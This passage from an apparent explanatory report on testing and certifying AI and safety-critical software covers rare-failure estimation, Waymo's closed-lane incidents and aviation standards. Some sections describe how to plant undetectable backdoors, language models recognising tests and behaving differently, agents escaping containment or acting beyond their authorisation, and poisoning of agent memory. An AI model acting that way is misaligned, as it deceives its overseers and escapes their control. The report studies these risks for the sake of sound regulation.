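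Their method also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled directly from the altered copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. They observed the straight line in one pair of models. If the trend bends between the last measured blend and the original, the estimate will be wrong, and more samples from the same blends will not correct it.

### What each method needs

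| Method | Access to the model | Prompts | How it recognises a failure | Ordinary sample for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Weights | A formal distribution with independent tokens | One output token | 4.3 billion prompts |
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | A random sample of those expected in service | A fixed sentence, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer | Up to 100,000 prompts |
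| Dorman and colleagues | Ability to restart an answer midway | One chosen prompt | A score that rises gradually | 4.2 million answers |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights, and examples of unsafe answers | Any chosen prompt | A judge | 10,000 answers per prompt |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Scores for every possible next token, from the model and an unsafe variant | Any chosen prompt | A judge | 100,000 answers per prompt |

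The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and the model being tested fails once in a million queries. Among 3 million answers, the judge will flag about 300 safe ones and at most three harmful ones. People could recheck the flagged answers, but they could not reread the other 3 million to find harmful answers the judge missed. A judge that misses half the harmful answers would therefore roughly halve the estimated failure rate.

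### What a regulator could run with only query access

A regulator that can only send prompts and read answers can still sample answers and count failures, but it cannot steer a model's internal states or blend its token scores. To make the prompts realistic, it could simulate the model's deployment, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found that the simulated rates of misbehaviour were informative about the rates after release, even when the simulations started from public chat datasets, so an outside body could do this without the company's logs. But like any test that counts failures directly, this method has difficulty with very rare ones.

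The regulator could also use Jones and colleagues' forecast. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 queries. A prompt that produces no failures in 100 answers has no usable score, so if fewer than ten prompts produced any failures, the regulator would have to sample more answers to some of the others. The forecast would apply to the population the regulator drew its prompts from.

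*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that applies multilevel splitting using only prompts and answers. It generates strings of 40 tokens from random numbers and a small open model's vocabulary, then searches for those that produce the most extreme answers. The researchers used it to estimate how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens, which can be very expensive to compute. The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4, after 1,900 queries, and about one in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, after 3,700. The same number of ordinary queries to Claude would have produced about one such answer.

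These rates apply to strings that few users would ever type, and the researchers warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use. Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so a rule that used RareTrap would have to specify that model as well as the threshold. Length is also a convenient measure because it rises gradually, whereas a judge that gives only a few grades of harm would produce many ties, which can bias the estimate.

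A regulator could require the developer to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers, using a method that draws on the model's weights, and then check some of the estimates itself. If the developer estimates that a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 100,000 queries should produce about ten. The regulator could choose a few prompts and count the harmful answers, assuming the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. It couldn't practically check an estimate of one in a trillion.

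### From single answers to long agent tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and each step is another chance to fail. If every step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a 200-step task has about a one-in-5,000 chance of causing one. A failure rate measured on single answers could therefore look reassuring even when the rate per task is unacceptable.

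Importance sampling becomes much harder over long tasks. The weight of an answer is a product with one factor for each token, so small differences between the original and unsafe models accumulate, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% per token. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly as e^(0.01*n*), where *n* is the number of tokens. It increases by a factor of 2.7 for an answer of 100 tokens and 22,000 for one of 1,000, and the method would be useless for an agent that writes 10,000 tokens.

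Angell and colleagues limit this problem by switching back to the original model, after which every token has a factor of one. This works if the first few tokens decide the outcome, as they may when a model either refuses or begins to comply. It would not help much with failures that come late, such as an agent deleting a database at step 200.

Yang and colleagues instead train the unsafe model to cause the failure while penalising changes that make the weights unstable. They tested this method on more than 300 events whose probabilities were independently known, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.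 This is much stronger evidence about very rare events than the other methods have, but the tests used small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, and the events were simple properties of text.

Splitting looks more promising for agents. Liu and colleagues pause a model partway through its answers, copy the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original probability. All the tokens come from the original model, so the estimate doesn't rely on a product of ratios that could become unstable. To do this with an agent, a tester would also have to copy the state of its files, accounts and tools at each pause. The tester would need some sign that a run was heading for failure, and an unreliable sign could leave the estimate far too low in practice, even though the estimate is unbiased in theory.

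Simulating the environment adds another source of error. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to conversations, but this requires a simulated user who responds as real users would. Someone testing an agent would also have to simulate websites, colleagues and software, which raises the same doubts about realism as a driving simulator. Pernice and Aranguri suggest running their blended models through whole multi-turn tests, which would avoid the problem of weights, but they have not shown that the straight-line trend holds in such tests.

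For single answers, these methods can give useful estimates down to about one failure in 10,000 if the tester has the model's weights and a good judge. None of these studies compares an estimated rate of rare failures in long agent tasks with the results of ordinary runs. A regulator who wanted to limit such failures to one task in 10,000 would still need about 30,000 complete runs without such a failure.

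## When conditions of use differ from test conditions

Even 30,000 clean runs would support such a limit only if the agent's tasks in service resemble those in the test and the agent itself stays the same. Every measured failure rate depends on these two conditions. IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial control systems, makes the first one explicit. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the standard's method for testing protection systems assumes each kind of demand is as common in the test as in operation.

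The mix of test cases alone can change a result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have corrected for the mix by weighting the cat and dog results, as in importance sampling, but would have needed to know the real ratio.

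### How far a failure rate can move

Two bounds limit how much worse a system can perform in service than in its test. As before, *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of situation *x* in service and in the test, and *f*(*x*) is now the chance that the system fails in it. If no situation is more than *k* times as common in service as in the test, then

Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *k* · Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

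so the failure rate in service is at most *k* times the rate in the test.

The other bound uses the total variation distance *d*, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of situations in testing and its probability in service. The failure rate in service can exceed the rate in testing by at most *d*. If the rate in testing is one in a million and *d* is 0.01, the rate in service could be as high as 0.010001, or about one in a hundred.

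Suppose a shuttle policy fails on one test trip in a million:

| Difference between test and service | *k* | *d* | Highest possible failure rate in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on 1% of test trips and 2% of service trips | 2 | 0.01 | 2 in a million |
| No snow in the test, but snow on 1% of service trips | No limit | 0.01 | About 1 in 100 |

The first row assumes that rainy trips in service are like rainy trips in the test. Both rows have the same value of *d*. Because the test included rain, its results limit how often the policy can fail in rain, but they contain no information about snow, so the policy might fail on every snowy trip.

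To get a useful guarantee from *d* alone, the maker would have to show that *d* is about as small as the failure rate it wants to claim. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in a million is of an untested kind would take a record of 3 million trips, all of tested kinds. People could drive those trips, which makes this cheaper than testing the policy, but someone would still have to decide whether each trip resembled a tested one.

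Testing a situation only a few times is almost as bad as leaving it out. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system handles 3,000 test demands of five kinds without a failure, which shows at 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about one demand in 1,000. But only six of the tests were of the rarest kind. If that kind rises from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound becomes 40 times worse, about one in 25, because six tests without a failure show only that the system fails on fewer than 39% of such demands. With 300 extra tests of the rare kind, even the least favourable shift of that size would make the bound only about 2.3 times worse. That is only 10% more tests, but testers can add them only for situations they have thought of.

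### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have had repeated trouble with roadworks despite a record of more than 270 million driverless miles. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A passenger told a television station that his car had reached 70 miles an hour in the closed lane (The Washington Times, 2026).

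Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department cited three cars that had entered an active closure near Burlingame and another that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's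 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed lanes. The second concerned junctions where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

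None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they do not affect Waymo's finding that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The ban can be justified even if that figure is right, because the department was concerned with how often the cars drove into places where people were working. A regulator would need to know how many closures the cars encountered to turn the 13 incidents in spring and the 11 in autumn into failure rates.

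The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days. Cars that run the same software and pass the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so an average over all trips can hide a high local risk. Suppose a fleet meets a closure on one trip in 100,000 and drives into a tenth of the closures it meets. That averages one incursion per million trips. But if a road crew closes a lane on a busy route and 200 of the cars pass it that night, about 20 will drive in.

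Another gap between test conditions and actual use appeared in extreme weather. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes an earlier recall of about 3,800 vehicles, after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Roadworks may confuse a robotaxi by accident, but an enemy or a fraudster picks inputs because they cause failures. An attacker who knows one such input, such as the rare kind of prompt on which the language model failed, can use it repeatedly. The bound based on *k* is useless here, since the attacker can make a one-in-a-million input a million times as common as in the test.

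For image classifiers, such inputs are hard to eliminate. Mathematicians have shown that when inputs have many dimensions, as pictures with thousands of pixels do, an input usually lies fairly close to one the classifier would label differently. A regulator could instead measure how much effort an attack takes, for example by giving a skilled team the model's weights and a month to make it fail. This would be useful evidence, but it would have no confidence level, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

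Pan and colleagues describe attacks in which someone other than the user can plant false material in the documents an agent retrieves or in its stored memory, which can later steer its actions. They would include adversarial conditions in the stated conditions of use, so that a reliability claim specifies which attacks it covers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer can go further and build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism for making the model fail that outsiders have no practical way to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it make tiny changes to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, so that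 the model approves it.

One way to build it uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature is valid. The company adds this check to the model, treating one part of each application as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added code decides the answer. Otherwise, the model works normally.

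Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. At a common security level, an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 10²² years at a billion attempts a second. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check, even if they couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The developer departs from the agreed training procedure only by tampering with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids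 of points in many dimensions.

This stronger result applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first layer stays random during training. Developers of driving policies and language models train every layer, so the result does not directly apply to those systems. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Later work, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), examines the question for other kinds of model.

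Some attackers cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective backdoor. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult.

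Given the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, a regulator can't conclude from a clean test that nobody is able to make the system fail at will. For some networks, inspecting the weights would not settle the matter either. The work does not show that any particular system has a backdoor, and it does not invalidate a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs, since those will almost never contain the trigger. A shuttle with a backdoor could pass the town's test fairly and be as safe as the test suggests until someone used the key.

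A regulator could reduce the risk of a backdoor by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues think this suits a developer that provides only computing power, and is much harder to apply to one that also provides the expertise. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, though removing all backdoors requires strong assumptions about the task. A separate speed limiter on the shuttle needs no such assumptions, because it caps the speed whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

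### Adaptation, updates and learning in service

People also change their behaviour without meaning any harm. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of the shuttle at one crossing in 1,000 during the test. After a year of service they have learned that it always brakes, and they step out at one crossing in 100. The resulting collisions could become ten times as common, although the policy is the same. A test before the service opened could not have revealed this change, because pedestrians learned from the service itself that the shuttle brakes.

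AI agents that work together raise a similar problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. In some hierarchies, agents acted outside their authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more tasks. Testing an agent alone therefore gives only weak evidence of how a group of agents will behave.

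*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring how often each type of situation occurs once the system is in service, recalculating the risk when the frequencies change, and running more tests where needed. For the shuttle, a camera at the crossing could count how often people step out.

Updates break the other condition, that the system stays the same. For an agent, Pan and colleagues would retest the affected parts after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. Even an update meant to fix a known fault may not work. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, the agency began examining whether the software update had failed.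 Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that, after a repair, it can be more cautious to keep counting the earlier failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. The town's limit of one collision per 4,000 hours requires 12,000 hours of testing without a collision, or about 19,000 with one. If the shuttle has a collision after 1,000 hours and the maker retrains it, restarting the test would require 12,000 more hours, while keeping the collision in the count would require about 18,000. If the collision comes after 9,000 hours, restarting is stricter, because it would require 12,000 more hours instead of about 10,000. The town could require whichever test is longer.

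A system that learns in service may never build up a record. If the shuttle retrained itself every night, no version would run for more than 24 hours, and 24 hours without a collision show only that it collides no more than once every eight hours. Pan and colleagues would treat the system as a new version after each change it keeps, and qualify it again.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Some language models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model could do this perfectly, the test and real use would have no situation in common, *d* would be 1, and neither bound would limit the failure rate. Even partial recognition can make the bound based on *d* useless. If a model correctly sorts 75% of an equal mix of tests and real conversations, *d* is at least 0.5.

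Test results could overstate or understate how well a model behaves in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

Researchers disagree about how common evaluation awareness is and what causes it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished tests from real use better than chance but less well than people did. Across 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that awareness depended mainly on whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions, and less on model size. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) says awareness appears to grow with size. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's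 alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. These findings are reassuring for a rule that allows one failure in 20, but if the limit is one in a million, a 1% change in behaviour would be 10,000 times the permitted rate. A regulator would therefore have to compare test results with failures recorded in service, or use real conversations to build tests that are hard to recognise.

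### Restricting the conditions of use

The main remedy is to restrict where and when a system operates, what it may act on, and how many copies run at once, so that conditions of use stay within those tested. The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons follow this approach. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives the civilian examples of a self-moving crane in a factory and a heavy truck in an open mine. Such machines may still need to be extremely safe, for instance if they carry dangerous materials, but they are easier to assess because their surroundings are simpler and their makers are under less pressure to change them quickly.

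In the snow example, the town could cancel the shuttle whenever it snowed. If nothing else differed, the trips in service would then match those in the test, and the guarantee would improve from about one failure in 100 trips to one in a million. But the town would have to enforce the restriction almost perfectly. If the operator still ran one snowy trip in 100, about one trip in 10,000 would be in untested conditions, and the guarantee would be only about one failure in 10,000 trips.

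Restricting a licence to fewer conditions can raise the failure rate above the one measured in testing. Suppose the maker tests the shuttle around the clock, with a tenth of its hours in darkness, and the town then licenses it only for the dark hours. Darkness is now ten times as common as in the test, so the failure rate could be ten times the measured one. The maker would have to test enough in the permitted conditions to support a claim about them alone.

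Restrictions are most reliable when the policy does not have to recognise where they apply. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways because a map shows where the freeways are. A rule to stay out of closed lanes is much harder to enforce, since the cars' failure to recognise those lanes was part of the original problem. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to help its cars avoid planned closures, but road crews also close lanes at short notice.

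Critics object that nobody can enforce such restrictions in war. A commander can choose where and when to launch a weapon, but cannot control what enters the area afterwards. The enemy can use decoys, drive military vehicles among civilian ones, or jam the navigation signals that keep the weapon within its boundary.

The same objection applies on the open internet. A company can choose its agent's tasks, but strangers write the pages that the agent reads. Keeping the agent inside a closed system may not work either. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with the usual safeguards reduced or disabled, in which agents broke out of their containment or used an available connection to affect real systems. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce any restriction on their use.

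This is a strong objection to relying on a measured failure rate in those settings, but some restrictions work even against an adversary. A drone with fuel for ten minutes cannot reach a city an hour away, and an agent with read-only access cannot change the data it reads. These restrictions limit the damage but do not make the conditions of use more like the test. If an army sends a weapon over a city where the enemy is trying to mislead the weapon, the restrictions may still leave many civilians within its reach, and the failure rate from the test range puts no upper limit on the rate in battle.

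## How safety-critical industries certify software

Modern airliners depend on software that nobody has tested long enough to show that it meets aviation's safety target. Regulators approve it mainly by checking how the developer specified, wrote and verified it. Some other industries assign software a reliability figure, but they either struggle to prove the figure or limit how high a reliability anyone may claim.

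### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation's target applies to what happens to the aircraft, whichever component is at fault. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives an acceptable probability for each class of failure:

| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly reduced safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
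| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation that British officials made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. To avoid having to analyse every hazard on the aircraft together to check that total, they assumed there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. On an aircraft with 300 such failures, each could meet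 its limit while the total was three times what the officials intended.

The FAA generally rejects an aircraft design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It can also reject a design that meets the numerical limit on failure rate if experience indicates that the failure can happen. But a design with a calculated rate three times the limit may still comply. Analysts also don't have to predict every condition of use. If the design allows the aircraft to land in fog, they usually assume that it will meet fog instead of estimating how often.

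Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for hardware by multiplying the rates of parts that fail independently. This does not work for two flight computers that run the same program, because a single bug can stop both. The safety assessment therefore needs a failure rate for the program or some other reason to trust it.

The FAA lets developers of complex systems use "development assurance", a planned set of activities meant to catch mistakes in the requirements, design and code, instead of relying on exhaustive testing, because nobody can test every state of such a system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The FAA also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots make mistakes, so specialists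 judge whether a crew can reasonably do what the design expects of them.

Daniels and Tudor also argue that a long clean record can be worthless as a forecast. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. The usual formula would have put its failure rate below one per 11,700 hours. The example is a stronger argument against careless testing than against failure rates, since a tester who thought of leap days could have set the clock to one.

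### DO-178C step by step

Suppose a developer writes the software for an airliner's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Under DO-178C and the safety assessment that precedes it, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. **Severity.** Engineers list the ways the function could fail and classify each by its effect. Reversers that deploy in flight could cause a crash, so that failure is catastrophic.
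2. **Assurance level.** The worst effect to which the software could contribute determines its level. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor ones. Level E is for software that cannot affect safety.
3. **Objectives.** Level A has 71 objectives, such as showing that the requirements are accurate and consistent. Level B has 69, C has 62 and D has 26. At higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.
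4. **Traceability.** The developer links each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to code and tests. If a reviewer finds code that serves no requirement, the developer must remove it or justify it.
5. **Coverage.** The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures how much of the code they exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways.

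Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the code allows reverse thrust only if the left wheels and the right wheels are both on the ground. Three tests are enough: both on the ground, only the left, and only the right. A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

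None of these steps measures how often the software fails. Catastrophic failures must be a hundred times less likely than hazardous ones, but level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, along with stricter coverage requirements and more independent checks. Nobody has shown that these additions make software fail a hundred times less often.

### Industries that put numbers on software

IEC 61508, the standard for industrial control systems, does attach failure rates to its safety integrity levels, or SILs. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands, along with the failure-free operation that an annex to the standard lists as sufficient evidence for software already in use:

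| Level | Failures per demand, for systems that seldom have to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous operation | Clean hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
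| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

The hours in the last column are enough to show a failure rate at the strict end of each band, and a tenth as many are enough for the lax end. The town's shuttle has 10,000 failure-free hours and would need 300,000 to show a rate at the lax end of SIL 1, the lowest level.

The standard nevertheless makes testing the main way to validate software. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on IEC 61508, calls this requirement astonishing, because nobody could run enough tests for software that operates continuously at SIL 2 or above. A companion chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, considers the annex almost inapplicable to most software, because its requirements for unchanged software and matching conditions of use are so strict. In practice, developers also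 use the development techniques the standard recommends for each level. Much of their evidence therefore concerns process, as in aviation, even though each level has a numerical target.

The amount of testing required is more practical for a system that seldom has to act, such as one that shuts down a reactor. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure put it at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, the level experts eventually accepted for the software at Sizewell B.

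Nuclear assessors in Britain also use claim limits, which cap the reliability that a developer may claim, whatever its calculations show. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives a limit of one in 100,000 per operating hour for common-cause faults, which disable several channels of a system together. Suppose a developer's system has two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the developer calculates that both will fail together once in 100 million hours. It still may not claim that common-cause faults are rarer than one in 100,000 hours. The exact cap is a matter of judgement, but it stops developers from claiming very high reliability just by multiplying the failure rates of less reliable channels.

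### Process evidence and aviation's record

The strongest criticism of certifying software by its development process is that nobody has established how well a good process predicts a low failure rate. A factory can judge its production line by sampling the products, because they are nearly identical, but the National Research Council points out that software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The council accepts that a better process can produce better software, but considers the correlation too weak to be evidence of dependability, since even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

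Jackson argues in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a software testing criterion, is extremely costly and that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. He also notes that US regulators had certified a radiation therapy machine whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in Panama in 2001.

Daniels and Tudor reply by citing aviation's service record. DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, dates from 1992, and DO-178C made only minimal changes to its core. By 2021, after nearly 30 years and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software developed to the standard failing to implement its requirements correctly.

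This is strong evidence. If the fleet averaged 15,000 jets that each flew 3,000 hours a year, it flew about 1.35 billion hours over 30 years. With no losses caused by software, the 95% upper bound is about two per billion hours for all of an aircraft's software together, whereas the target allows one per billion hours for each kind of catastrophic failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a developer would learn of such reliability only after very long use. That still holds, but the industry has now accumulated that experience.

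However, the record excludes accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor list four of these, including the Warsaw overrun. At São Paulo in 2007, an Airbus A320 overran the runway after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. The requirements allowed a reverser to deploy only if both levers were at idle or in reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

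Adding those four accidents would still give a rate of only about three per billion hours, but a fleet-wide average can hide a dangerous new design. Both 737 MAX accidents happened within two years of the aircraft's entry into service, and they would barely change a 30-year average. We also can't tell from the record how much DO-178 contributed to safety, because the FAA attributes the safety of aircraft systems to fail-safe design as well as to its guidance, and there is no comparable fleet with software written to a weaker standard.

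According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA favours extra protection, such as different software in different channels. Daniels and Tudor think the evidence for using different software is weak, because separately written programs often fail together. They would put more effort into requirements and mathematical proof, though Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs.

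The safety record of conventional software does not carry over to learned policies. That record comes from programs that people wrote from requirements, and the practices that may have made those programs safe do not work on neural networks.

### Where the method fails for a learned policy

The first step, classifying the severity of failures, works as well for a learned policy as for any other software, since it depends only on what the aircraft or vehicle would do. The objectives are harder to apply, because most of them rely on requirements detailed enough to turn into code. Traceability is also a problem, since nobody can match a network's weights to requirements.

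Code coverage remains easy to measure for a neural network, but it no longer shows how thoroughly the software has been tested. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and every input passes through nearly all of it. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network that recognises runways and one that recognises cats could run the same code and differ only in their weights. The same test would give both full coverage, so coverage would not reveal that a developer had installed the wrong network in an aircraft.

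Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's answers slightly, so tests of the original network may not apply to the version that flies. Reviewers therefore have to check the conversion too, a step seldom needed for conventional software.

### New standards for aircraft

EASA mainly replaces the missing steps with "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing going up the other. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and validating it, which makes a W. The developer must document where the data came from, check that they cover the intended conditions and have correct labels, test the model on separate data,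 and show that converting the model to run on the aircraft did not degrade it.

One of EASA's objectives is a quantified bound on how well the model will perform on data it has not seen. This reintroduces the kind of number that DO-178C avoids, along with the usual limits of testing. If a runway detector makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent test images, its error rate is below about one in 33,000 at 95% confidence, provided the images in service are like those in the test. That might be good enough for a system that advises a pilot, but it is far above one in a billion.

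EASA's early guidance reflects this gap. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the agency would initially accept machine learning only at the lower assurance levels, which exclude software that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. It would also accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only if training ends before the model goes into service. If nobody can fully explain how a model works, EASA expects additional safety measures but does not automatically reject the model, whereas the ICRC's proposal would rule out a weapon that was similarly opaque.

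The agency has since widened its work. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people, systems that act under human oversight, and "advanced automation" with little or no human intervention. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover the first two. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In June 2026, the agency released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, but it is guidance for consultation and not yet a rule (EASA, 2026).

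The industry's own standard is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019. They first reviewed why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The standard meant to fill the gaps, ED-324/ARP6983, has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, but a later schedule gave June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

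At the start of December 2026, the main aviation documents stood as follows:

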